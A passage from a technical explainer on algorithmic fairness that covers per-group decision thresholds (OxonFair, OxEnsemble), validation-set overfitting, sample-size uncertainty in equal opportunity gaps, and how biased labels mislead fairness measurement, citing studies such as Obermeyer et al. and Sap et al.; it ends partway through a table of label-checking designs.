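A network's mistakes on held-out data show which group it serves worse. A developer can use them to narrow the equal opportunity gap without retraining the network, by changing the score each group needs for a positive prediction.

### Choosing a threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues proposed this kind of adjustment in 2016, together with equal opportunity itself. It works on a fixed score, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out, so it leaves the underlying model alone. The developer

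1. trains the network as usual,
2. runs it on the validation set and records each person's score, label and group,
3. counts the true and false positives in each group at every candidate threshold,
4. finds the combinations of thresholds that meet a fairness constraint and picks the one that does best on an objective such as accuracy, and
5. measures the result on a separate test set.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a network to detect a disease in scans. The validation set has 200 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group have the disease.

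| Threshold | A: sick patients detected (of 100) | A: false alarms (of 100) | B: sick patients detected (of 50) | B: false alarms (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 35 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 96 | 30 | 45 | 14 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the network classifies 87.3% of patients correctly, but it detects 90% of sick patients in group A and only 70% in group B. If the hospital accepts a gap in detection rates of at most five percentage points, only two of the nine possible pairs of thresholds qualify. Using 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B gives a detection rate of 70% in both groups and an accuracy of 82.7%. Using 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B gives 90% in both groups and an accuracy of 87.0%, so the hospital chooses this pair.

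The rejected pair of thresholds would have equalized error rates by levelling down. Only the accuracy objective ruled it out, though requiring a detection rate of at least 85% would have excluded it directly. The chosen pair still raises false alarms in group B from 3 to 14. Adjusting thresholds changes which mistakes the network makes but doesn't make it better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

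The validation gap is now zero, but the hospital chose the thresholds to make it small, so that figure is too optimistic to report. On a test set of the same size, the network might detect 89 of 100 sick patients in group A and 42 of 50 in group B, a gap of five points. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) also keeps a separate test set, using 30% of the data for training, 35% for the adjustment and 35% for testing, and averages the results over 50 random seeds.

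The hospital can change the gap in error rates it allows without retraining the network. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes a method that trains one model and then computes new thresholds for whatever gap the user will tolerate. If the model already meets that limit, the thresholds don't change.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because one threshold per group usually cannot match both true positive and false positive rates across groups. The 2016 solution is to use two thresholds in a group and choose between them at random for each person.

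### Building the thresholds into a network

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a free toolkit that automates this search. It sorts each group's scores once and keeps running totals of positive and negative labels down the list, which gives the counts at every threshold without going through the data again. It then tries the combinations of thresholds across groups. With 50 candidate thresholds per group, two groups have 2,500 combinations and five groups have over 300 million. On census data, the search took 0.04 seconds for two racial groups and 43 seconds for five.

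Photographs pose another problem, because they don't come with a record of the person's group. OxonFair therefore gives the network extra outputs that predict the group. Let f(x) be the network's ordinary score for photograph x, and let g_A(x) and g_B(x) be the outputs for the two groups, trained to be 1 for the person's own group and 0 for the other. The network makes a positive prediction if

f(x) − t_A × g_A(x) − t_B × g_B(x) ≥ 0

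where t_A and t_B are the groups' thresholds. If the group outputs are exactly right, this is the same as requiring a score of t_A from people in group A and t_B from people in group B. For an ambiguous face, the threshold falls somewhere between the two.

All three outputs are weighted sums of the same list of numbers, h(x), which the earlier layers compute from the photograph. If f(x) = w_f · h(x) + b_f, and the group outputs have the same form, the rule becomes

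(w_f − t_A w_A − t_B w_B) · h(x) + (b_f − t_A b_A − t_B b_B) ≥ 0

Once the developer has found the thresholds on validation data, a single merged output with new weights replaces the original one, so the finished network is no larger than a normal classifier. People don't have to state their group to use the network, but it still applies different standards to the groups it detects, which raises doubts about whether it is legal.

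The group outputs will sometimes be wrong, so OxonFair measures the gap between the true groups, which the validation set records. Suppose the network mistakes 20% of group B's sick patients for members of group A. If group B's threshold detects 90% of the sick patients it is applied to and group A's detects 70%, the search uses group B's real detection rate, which is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. If the outputs carried no information about the group, both groups would get the same mixture of thresholds, so no choice of thresholds could treat them differently.

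### Results on tables and photographs

Delaney and colleagues compared OxonFair with Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit, whose method enforces equal opportunity on the training set. Each cell shows the accuracy, then the equal opportunity gap in percentage points.

| Model and data | Fairlearn, training | Fairlearn, test | OxonFair, validation | OxonFair, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult census data | 100%, 0 | 81%, 8.8 | 82%, 2.0 | 81%, 1.1 |
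| Random forest, Adult census data | 100%, 0 | 86%, 7.5 | 86%, 1.6 | 86%, 3.3 |
| XGBoost, heart attack records | 100%, 0 | 89%, 11.8 | 90%, 0.6 | 87%, 2.9 |

Fairlearn had nothing to correct because the models scored perfectly on the training data. Such scores are unusual for tabular data. They arose because Delaney and colleagues kept the models' default settings, which let a decision tree keep splitting until it has separated almost everyone. Careful tuning would have avoided much of the problem. The heart attack comparison is also partly artificial, because the researchers removed half of the men without complications to create a gap.

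On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they tested 26 labels with men and women as the groups. The labels are of three kinds: those that mean much the same for both sexes, such as "smiling"; those that depend on sex, such as "young"; and those that annotators applied inconsistently, such as "big nose". The cells again give accuracy and gap.

| Type of label | Ordinary training | Separate outputs for men and women | OxonFair |
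|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of gender | 93.1%, 16.5 | 92.6%, 7.8 | 92.8%, 3.2 |
| Dependent on gender | 86.7%, 26.4 | 85.6%, 6.5 | 85.8%, 3.9 |
| Inconsistently labelled | 83.0%, 21.9 | 82.3%, 17.2 | 82.1%, 2.4 |

For the gender-dependent labels, the gap fell by more than 22 points, while accuracy fell by less than one point. The lowest accuracy for any combination of sex and label rose from 43.4% to 52.5%, so levelling down does not seem to explain the smaller gap.

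They gained much more when OxonFair chose thresholds to raise that lowest accuracy, which reached 78.5%. The equal opportunity gap was still only 4.0 points, but overall accuracy fell to 82.3%. On the 32 labels that Zietlow and colleagues had used for their synthetic photographs, adaptive g-SMOTE, which generates faces to improve the weakest group, brought the worst combination to 68.1%. Choosing thresholds for the same objective brought it to 78.5%, with slightly higher overall accuracy.

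Group thresholds also reduce the accuracy lost by enforcing minimum rates. To guarantee a true positive rate of 90% for both sexes with a single threshold, a developer has to lower it for everyone, including the sex that already meets the minimum. Across the 26 labels, this left an ordinary network with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for OxonFair.

An independent test by Tan and colleagues gave more mixed results. They ran OxonFair on six image datasets and scored equalized odds out of 100. OxonFair beat their tuned baseline on three, including HAM10000, the skin lesion photographs (99.3 against 86.8). It lost on the other three, including CelebA's "wavy hair" label (78.1 against 81.9) and Facet, a set of photographs of people (83.4 against 96.5). Tan and colleagues selected models by accuracy in each group, not by equalized odds, so the test did not directly measure what OxonFair can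 do when equal error rates are the goal.

The high scores on skin photographs may also be misleading, because the thresholds could be giving nearly everyone the same answer. That could explain why OxonFair's demographic parity score on HAM10000 was 99.3 as well, up from 81.5 for the baseline. Delaney and colleagues warn that strict equalized odds constraints can produce almost constant classifiers when each group has one threshold.

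### Why text was harder

Delaney and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to detect hate speech in Polish tweets and toxic comments in Jigsaw, a large set of English online comments. The groups were men and women for the tweets, and Christian, Muslim and other for Jigsaw. They used OxonFair to search for thresholds that kept the validation gap under five points and maximized accuracy, balanced accuracy or F1, which combines the true positive rate with the positive predictive value.

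| Method | Tweets: balanced accuracy | Tweets: gap | Jigsaw: balanced accuracy | Jigsaw: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.2% | 21.4 | 74.8% | 7.3 |
| Equal opportunity penalty in training | 59.6% | 13.2 | 68.8% | 4.6 |
| OxonFair, maximizing accuracy | 60.7% | 8.5 | 60.5% | 2.4 |
| OxonFair, maximizing F1 | 69.1% | 2.1 | 69.5% | 3.8 |
| OxonFair, maximizing balanced accuracy | 71.2% | 7.3 | 74.2% | 4.8 |

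OxonFair narrowed the gap in every case, but two of its three results on tweets missed the five-point target. Delaney and colleagues suggest that text was harder than photographs because someone's gender or religion is harder to infer from a short message than from a photograph of their face, and because the text datasets had few positive examples, which makes every estimate unstable. To separate these explanations, they repeated the search with each person's true group. This did not reliably improve the results, so they concluded that the shortage of data mattered more.

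For one gender, the Polish data had only 13 hateful tweets in the validation set and 29 in the test set. A single tweet therefore changed that group's validation rate by 7.7 percentage points, more than the maximum gap OxonFair was set to allow.

Another Jigsaw experiment compared comments about Black and Asian people, with only 25 toxic comments about Asian people in the test set. OxonFair's gap was 2.1, 11.9 or 0.4 points, depending on the objective. When it used the true groups, which should have made the task easier, the gaps were 12.3, 16.4 and 20.5 points. Because the gaps grew with better information, the results are probably mostly noise, and the 0.4-point gap is weak evidence too.

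### Penalties computed on held-out data

If penalties fail because there is no gap on the training set, a developer could also compute them on held-out data. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this in 2021 on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays with labels for five conditions. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks an image with the condition above one without it. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

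| Penalty | Data used for the penalty | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | training | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equal loss | held-out | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalized odds | training | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equalized odds | held-out | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Demographic parity | training | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Demographic parity | held-out | 0.008 | 0.054 |

All three penalties computed on held-out data widened the test gap, and the equalized odds penalty almost doubled it. Cherepanova and colleagues think the network overfitted the penalty to the validation set. The penalty affects every weight in the network, so training with it makes the held-out images a second training set.

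Thresholds probably do better mainly because they have far fewer ways to fit the validation set. If a group has 100 positive examples in that set, a threshold can divide them into accepted and rejected in only 101 ways, because it accepts every example that scores above it. A network with enough weights to memorize any set of labels can divide them in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and many of those divisions would equalize the error rates on these people but not on others.

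One of Tan and colleagues' methods lies between the two. It refits only the last layer of a network, using a small sample balanced between groups. It improved validation performance for both groups in all seven datasets, but improved test performance for both in only two.

Overfitting does not fully explain the X-ray table. The held-out penalties slightly widened the AUC gap between the sexes even on the validation set, where an overfitted network should perform well. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the penalties were also poor substitutes for the AUC gap. AUC depends only on how the network ranks the images within each sex, so raising every woman's score by the same amount could satisfy an equalized odds penalty without changing the AUC for women. Separate thresholds for each sex would not have changed the gap either, so the experiment does not directly contradict the results of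 OxonFair.

Another weakness is that the test set had only 234 images. If each sex had 30 images with a condition and 90 without, and the true AUC was 0.80 for both, a standard approximation implies that the measured AUCs would differ by more than 0.05 about half the time. So the baseline's test gap of 0.047 could be chance, and on the much larger validation set the gap was only 0.007. The differences between the penalties are little more reliable.

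Their face recognition experiment had a larger test set, with 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people. A weak held-out penalty reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 4.8 points to 4.3, and a stronger one raised it to 6.0. The strongest reduced it to 3.2 points, but only because accuracy collapsed to 16% for men and 13% for women. Held-out penalties helped little in this experiment, although the paper's statement that they made fairness worse in every case is too strong.

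### Equal by sex, unequal by age

Only the equal loss penalty on training data appeared to work in the X-ray table. It helped most with consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, reducing the test gap between men and women from 0.088 to 0.016. But when Cherepanova and colleagues divided the same patients by age, the differences between age groups had grown. They call this fairness gerrymandering, in which the network moves its decision boundary to satisfy a constraint on one attribute and harms groups defined by another.

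Something similar can happen with thresholds. Lowering the threshold for women changes the predictions for those who scored just below the old one, and they may be mostly older women. Treating each combination of sex and age as a group would prevent this, but it leaves fewer positive examples in each group. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) instead uses a training penalty intended to cover age, race and sex together, and tunes the penalty's strength on validation data.

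### How many positive examples are enough

The equal opportunity gap depends only on people with positive labels, so even a large validation set may contain too few of them to estimate the gap well. The table assumes two groups, each with a true positive rate of 80%, and thresholds that the developer fixed in advance.

| Positive examples in each group | 95% margin of error on the gap | Average gap that would appear by chance |
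|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±25 points | 10 points |
| 100 | ±11 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.1 points | 0.5 points |

With 100 positive examples per group, a perfectly fair classifier would show a gap of 4.5 points on average, so a reported four-point gap means very little.

Searching for the best threshold adds a limited amount of uncertainty. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, if a group has 1,000 positive examples, there is at least a 95% chance that its measured true positive rate is within 4.3 points of the real one at every threshold at once. With 100 positive examples, the limit is 13.6 points. No comparable guarantee exists for a network that can memorize the validation set.

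Newer work gives guarantees for more specific methods. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proves how much data is enough to estimate the best equal opportunity thresholds from data that record each person's probability of a positive label. For precise estimates, this amount grows with the inverse fourth power of a group's share of positives, so halving the share multiplies the amount by 16. This is a worst-case figure, and less data may be enough in practice. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) gives upper limits on the true equal opportunity gap. Limits of this type are looser the further training has moved the classifier from a starting point chosen before seeing the data.

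Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, turn the uncertainty into a safety margin for minimum rates. To be confident that the true positive rate on a test set will be at least k, a developer should require a validation rate of

k + z × √( k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n) )

where m and n are the numbers of positive examples in the validation and test sets, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a minimum of 70% with 50 positive examples in each set, the validation rate has to be 85%. With 500 in each, 75% is enough. For a minimum of 50%, they advise having at least 20 positive examples per group in both sets, since the formula is unreliable below that. The formula also treats the threshold as given, so a developer who picks it on the same validation set should allow a little more.

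The network can't learn from examples in the validation set, which is a problem when a group has only a few dozen examples. Rystrøm and colleagues reduce this problem by training 21 small classifiers on top of one shared network. They hold back a different part of the data from each classifier and use that part to set the classifier's thresholds. The final answer is a majority vote. Together, the classifiers can learn from all the data outside the test set.

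Majority voting helps if each classifier detects more than half of a group's positive cases and the classifiers' mistakes are fairly independent. Three independent classifiers that each detect 70% of cases will together detect 78%, but three that each detect 40% will together detect only 35%. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore recommend minimum detection rates above 50%. Equal opportunity is harder to preserve, because voting may help one group more than another.

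They tested the method on three medical datasets. On two sets of skin images they required a minimum true positive rate, and on a set of eye images they enforced equal opportunity. Compared with OxonFair, the method was one to three points more accurate on all three and had smaller fairness violations on two. On Fitzpatrick17k, the skin dataset with 60 positive examples in its smallest group, its violation was slightly larger, at 0.057 against OxonFair's 0.048.

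### Using the same validation set again and again

Developers usually run more than one search, trying another network or objective and checking the same validation set each time. Suppose they compare 20 classifiers, each with a true gap of five points, on 100 positive examples per group. If the measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be under two points about 98% of the time. Classifiers actually make some of the same mistakes, which weakens the effect, but the one with the smallest measured gap will still tend to look fairer than it is.

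For each combination of method and dataset in their benchmark, Tan and colleagues recorded whether the method helped both groups, one group or neither on the validation set, and then did the same on the test set. The two results agreed in only 49 of 90 cases. RandAugment, which randomly distorts photographs, was the only method whose results agreed on all seven datasets.

More flexible adjustments are more vulnerable to overfitting the validation data. Delaney and colleagues gave each group several thresholds, which allows a closer fit to equalized odds. This was clearly better than one threshold per group on validation data, but the advantage disappeared on test data. There, using one threshold per group kept more closely to the fairness limit, although it lost more accuracy.

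### When group membership is unknown

OxonFair can predict people's groups when the network is in use, but it needs their true groups in the validation set. Many organizations don't have this information, and the group labels in research datasets are often annotators' guesses. Delaney and colleagues point out that the gender labels in CelebA, and the race and religion labels in their text data, may not match how people would describe themselves.

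*FairNet* (2025) describes a method that corrects a network by adding a small set of weights, with versions for different amounts of group information. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the version without group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 67.3% to 73.1%, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The version with full group information did better. An evaluator still needs group labels to check whether the correction worked, even if the correction itself doesn't use them.

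### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that the people in the validation set resemble the people the classifier will assess later. If the disease becomes more or less common but nothing else changes, the true positive rates stay the same, because they are calculated only from people who have the disease. The equal opportunity gap therefore stays the same too, although accuracy can change and other thresholds may become better.

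A change in how sick people score is more serious. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces fainter images of group B's patients, the threshold of 0.3 might detect 80% of their cases instead of 90%, while group A's rate stays at 90%. The ten-point gap would return, and the hospital would not discover this until it had confirmed diagnoses for enough new patients.

Cherepanova and colleagues trained a face recognition network to separate women's faces from one another more strongly than men's. On held-out validation photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. On photographs of people who were not in the training set, it rose from 4.2 points to 8.1.

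## Testing against biased labels, and checking the labels

Testing on held-out data measures how well a classifier predicts labels it did not train on. Those labels usually come from the same managers, doctors or annotators as the training labels, so they can contain the same bias. Whether that bias hides unfairness in the classifier depends largely on whether the labellers' mistakes follow a pattern the classifier can learn.

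### When held-out labels mislead

Suppose the managers in the hiring example rejected the 20 qualified people in group B because all 20 had attended a certain college. A network trained on the managers' file learns to reject group B applicants from that college. The developer tests it on 200 new applicants with the same mix of backgrounds, labelled by the same managers. The network matches every label, so its equal opportunity gap on held-out data is zero. Measured against who was qualified, its true positive rate is 100% in group A and 60% in group B. A larger test set labelled by these managers would make the estimated gap more precise but would not correct the error.

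The outcome is different if the managers picked the 20 people at random. The 30 qualified people whom they labelled "hire" are then a fair sample of all 50. A classifier that finds 80% of the qualified people in group B will find about 80% of those 30, so the measured true positive rate is right even though many labels are wrong. Sharma gives the general relation for label errors that depend only on a person's group and correct label:

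measured TPR = s × correct TPR + (1 − s) × correct FPR

Here s is the share of positively labelled people in the group who deserve that label, and the correct rates are those a developer would find with accurate labels. If the labellers err only by rejecting people who deserve a positive label, s is 1 and the measured rate equals the correct one.

The equal opportunity gap can therefore remain reliable despite a good deal of random label bias in the test set, but accuracy and false positive rates cannot. Both count it as an error when the classifier accepts someone who was wrongly rejected.

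### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of label bias by adding it themselves. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training and validation sets of seven datasets, but left the test labels unchanged. For each setting they trained ten classifiers, using logistic regression for tabular data and deep networks for medical images.

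The table gives the average equal opportunity gap in percentage points for five of the eight comparisons. The last column shows how well a separate classifier could predict group membership from the other features, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data and groups | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Groups distinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
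| Adult census data, men and women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| NIH chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, light and dark skin | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 0.89 |
| COMPAS, White and Black defendants | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables employment data, White people and others | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |

Flipping a fifth of the positive labels more than doubled the gap on the census data and created one on the X-rays. In the last two rows, the gap barely moved. When the features carry little information about group membership, a classifier cannot apply a harsher rule to one group alone, so it applies one to everyone. On the employment data, the true positive rate fell in both groups. On COMPAS, the gap after flipping every positive label in one group was no larger than the gap with the original labels. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the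 labels are sound.

Ceccon and colleagues also tried removing the disadvantaged group from the training data. In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it. On the X-rays, for example, the gap was 6 points with no women in the training set and 9 points with all of them included but a fifth of their positive labels flipped. Most of these differences were well within the variation between runs, so the evidence that a mislabelled group may be better off outside the training set comes mainly from one comparison of married and unmarried people in the census data. The result is still a reason to check how people label a group before collecting more data for it.

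The experiment has two limits. First, the "unbiased" test labels were simply the original COMPAS labels, which record reoffending as the justice system detected it, so the first column does not show what would happen with correct labels. Second, the flips were random among the group's positives. By Sharma's formula, a test set with the same kind of flips should have shown roughly the same gaps, as long as some positive labels remained. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias may go undetected when the training and test sets share it, but for the equal opportunity gap, this applies mainly to labeling errors that follow a pattern.

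### A measured gap that shrinks while the real one grows

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes of that kind. In image segmentation, a network marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour. The label is a mask, an outline that an annotator has filled in. The usual score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area that the network's mask and the annotator's mask share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Identical masks score 100%.

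Annotators can be systematically too cautious or too generous with one group, for instance when a lesion has less contrast against darker skin. Parikh and colleagues imitated this with CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 face photographs with segmentation masks. They shrank some of the women's masks at the edges and left the men's unchanged. They chose which masks to shrink at random, but the wrong pixels were always at the edge, so a network can learn to predict them.

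When measured against the altered masks, the IoU gap between men and women fell from 11.4 points with half of the women's masks shrunk to 10.0 with three quarters shrunk. But when measured against the original masks, the gap grew from 5.5 points to 17.0, and it reached 21.0 with all the women's masks shrunk.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a shrunken mask covers 80% of the original, giving an IoU of 80%. Suppose also that the network is perfect on men and, for women, draws whichever version was more common in training. If a quarter of the women's masks are shrunk, the network draws full masks. It loses 20 points on that quarter, so the measured gap is 5 points, although the real gap is zero. If three quarters are shrunk, the network draws shrunken masks and loses 20 points on the quarter of women whose masks are intact. The measured gap is again 5 points, but the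 real gap is 20. If all are shrunk, the measured gap disappears and the real gap is still 20. The measured gap therefore reflects how consistently the annotators label women, even when those labels are wrong.

Real networks switch less cleanly, but the experiment showed the same pattern. The measured gap was too large at 50% and too small at 75%, so a developer could not correct it by adding a fixed amount. Enlarging the masks instead of shrinking them also made the measurement misleading. With half of the women's masks enlarged, the measured gap was 8.3 points, while the real gap was 1.7.

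Training with a fairness penalty did not help. With half of the masks shrunk, the real gap was 5.5 points without a penalty for violating equalized odds and 5.7 with one computed against the altered masks. Parikh and colleagues had more success with a network that learned a separate annotation style for each group and then drew every mask in the men's style. This cut the real gap to 0.5 points, or to 8.9 when all of the women's masks were shrunk. But the developer has to know which group has the better labels. When the network instead inferred this from which group's labels were easier to fit early in training, the gaps were 4.2 and 16.1 points.

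### Looking for errors without correct labels

Nobody needs an audit to find errors they have added themselves. With real data there may be no correct labels to compare with, so Parikh and colleagues adapted a method called confident learning, which searches for labels that contradict a network's firm predictions. The audit

1. divides the images into five parts, trains a network on four of them and has it predict the fifth, and repeats this until every image has a prediction,
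2. calculates a threshold for each answer, which is the average probability the networks gave that answer for pixels with that label,
3. flags a pixel if the networks gave the opposite answer to its label with a probability at or above that answer's threshold, and
4. divides the number of flagged pixels in each image by the area that either mask covers, and averages the result over each group.

The first step is called cross-fitting. Without it the audit could fail completely, because a network with zero training error reproduces every label it trained on, including the wrong ones. Comparing flagged pixels inside and outside the annotators' masks also shows whether they drew too much or too little.

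On the face photographs, the estimated error rate for men stayed at about 3% throughout. For women it was 3.1% with the original masks, 9.3% when a quarter of the women's masks were shrunk and 15.0% when half were. The audit also detected that the women's masks were too small. But both signals weakened when all of the women's masks were shrunk, because all five networks had learned from the same faulty masks and so disagreed with the labels less.

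The audit can also fail in the opposite way, when the networks are wrong and the labels are right. On IMA++, a set of 2,394 skin photographs, it estimated an error rate of 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before anyone had altered a label. The annotators may have been less careful with darker skin, but lesions on darker skin may also be harder for a network to outline, perhaps because it has seen fewer of them. The audit's estimates don't distinguish between these explanations. Parikh and colleagues therefore treat them as indications of possible label bias and recommend checking them against a small set of verified masks.

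Applying the same rule to people instead of pixels shows how easily the audit can miss an unfair decision. Return to the original hiring example, where the managers labelled 50 qualified people "hire" in group A and 30 of the 50 in group B. Assume they chose the 30 at random, and that the networks in the audit estimate every probability perfectly. A qualified applicant from group A then has a 100% probability of a "hire" label and one from group B has 60%. The threshold for "hire" is the average over the 80 people with that label:

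(50 × 100% + 30 × 60%) / 80 = 85%

The 20 people whom the managers wronged have a probability of only 60%, so the audit flags none of them. The networks have learned to predict the managers' prejudice, so they no longer rate the labels it produced as very unlikely.

If the networks had no information about group membership, every qualified applicant would have an 80% probability of a "hire" label, because 80 of the 100 have one. The threshold would also be 80%, and the audit would flag all 20 qualified applicants labeled "reject". A developer should therefore keep group membership out of an audit model as far as possible, although other features usually reveal it. Removing group membership would still not expose the college rule if the rule applied to both groups and the file included the college, since the networks would predict those rejections with certainty.

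Ceccon and colleagues propose a different warning sign, the separation difference, which doesn't require correct labels. It compares how reliably a classifier scores positives above negatives in each group, and how reliably it scores one group's positives above the other group's negatives. Random flips make the disadvantaged group's labels harder to predict, which increases the separation difference. It rose with the share of flipped labels on nearly every dataset, though hardly at all on COMPAS. But Ceccon and colleagues give no threshold for concern, and they concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased labels from a real difference between the groups.

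### Health costs and toxic tweets

The best-known case of label bias in practice is a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this program. It was meant to find the sickest patients, but its label was the cost of each patient's care. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the label understated how ill Black patients were.

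The program was sound when judged by its own label, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But at the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Testing against held-out cost data would not have found the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they also had records of illness, an outcome closer to what the hospitals wanted to know.

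They then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it found that a label combining cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. Obermeyer and several co-authors drew on this experience in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which advises organizations to write down what they ideally want to predict and what their program really predicts, then compare the two for each group.

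These cost records were probably accurate. The bias came from using them to measure illness, so checking them for clerical errors would not have revealed it.

With text, the label is usually someone's judgement. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators in several widely used datasets were more likely to call a tweet toxic if it had features of African American English. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by other people. Annotators who were told a tweet's probable dialect called fewer of the African American English tweets offensive, so the original labels reflected at least partly how little the annotators knew about the writer.

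A positive label harms the writer here, so the relevant error is a false positive. A test against the same annotators' labels would not count these errors, as with PaLM 2 and the comments about Muslims.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A dataset's labels can therefore depend on whom a company hires to produce them.

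### When equal opportunity corrects the labels

The strongest argument for using equal opportunity with biased labels is the theorem in *Recovering from Biased Data*, which says that enforcing the criterion on the biased data can produce the best classifier for the correct labels. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and makes the same share of errors in each.
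- Those errors are random.
- The labellers turn a share ν of group B's positive labels into negative ones, again at random, and label group A correctly.
- There is unlimited training data.

If group B makes up a share r of the people and the best rule is wrong about a share η of them, recovery also requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

This inequality makes sure that rejecting everyone does not become the cheapest way to treat the groups equally.

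The harsher version of the hiring example meets all of these conditions except unlimited data. The managers labelled only 20 of group B's 50 qualified people "hire", chosen at random, so ν is 0.6, r is 0.5 and η is 0. The left-hand side of the inequality is 0.4. The table lists some possible rules for the 200 applicants.

| Rule | Errors against the labels | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Satisfies equal opportunity? |
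|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the qualified in A, reject everyone in B | 20 | 100% | 0% | no |
| Hire the qualified in both groups | 30 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Reject everyone | 70 | 0% | 0% | yes |
| Hire the qualified in A and everyone in B | 80 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Hire everyone | 130 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Repeat every label from memory | 0 | 100% | 100% | yes |

The first five rules use only a person's group and whether they are qualified. Equal opportunity excludes the cheapest of them, and the next cheapest is to hire the qualified people in both groups.

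The method relies mainly on the correct labels in group A, because rejecting all the qualified people there adds many errors. If group B is much larger, the method can fail. Suppose A has 40 applicants and B has 160, half of each group is qualified, and managers wrongly rejected 56 of B's 80 qualified people. Measured against the managers' labels, hiring all the qualified people would make 56 errors and rejecting everyone would make only 44, so a learner constrained by equal opportunity would reject everyone. Blum and Stangl show that if B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the method recovers that rule however many of B's positive labels the managers flip, as long as they leave some.

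The theorem does not cover the last row of the table. A network that memorizes all 200 labels has no errors and no equal opportunity gap when measured against them, so it satisfies the constraint while still rejecting the 30 qualified people. The claim that zero training error undoes the recovery is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, as neither Blum and Stangl nor Sharma analyse networks that memorize. A large network can treat each of the 200 applicants as a special case. The problem would not arise with unlimited data, since no rule based on a person's features can predict a random rejection.

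The same reasoning suggests that choosing each group's threshold on a validation set could correct some of the damage done in training, if the network still scores group B's qualified people above its unqualified ones. The network cannot have memorized the managers' random rejections in held-out data, and by Sharma's formula the equal opportunity gap there is close to the correct one. This too is an inference, and it fails if the rejections follow a pattern.

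Sharma extended the theorem in several ways. In the original setting, the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, so recovery fails whenever they don't hold. The best rule's errors can be unevenly spread, as long as each person's chance of being an exception stays below a fixed limit under one half. For arbitrary data, recovery works for a classifier that can abstain on uncertain cases, provided that the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the rest. The most general version allows any family of classifiers, but the best one must already be fair and must remain the best when the data changes slightly.

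The extension also shows that demographic parity can recover the best rule in some cases, such as the hiring variant, where the groups have equal shares of qualified people and every applicant is still in the file. Sharma also considers labels that pass through several successive biased stages. Under that model's conditions, recovery is possible for only a limited number of stages. The paper calls such models too simple to represent the biases in real data accurately.

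The assumption that mistakes are random is the hardest to defend. Unequal access to care, unfamiliarity with a dialect and prejudice against a college all produce errors that depend on a person's features. A developer who relies on the theorem needs some evidence that the errors are random, which requires checking labels.

### Four ways to check

The designs that researchers use differ mainly in where the comparison comes from.

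| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New labels for a random test sample, from independent labellers | how often the old labels are wrong, and in which group | mistakes that the new labellers share with the old |
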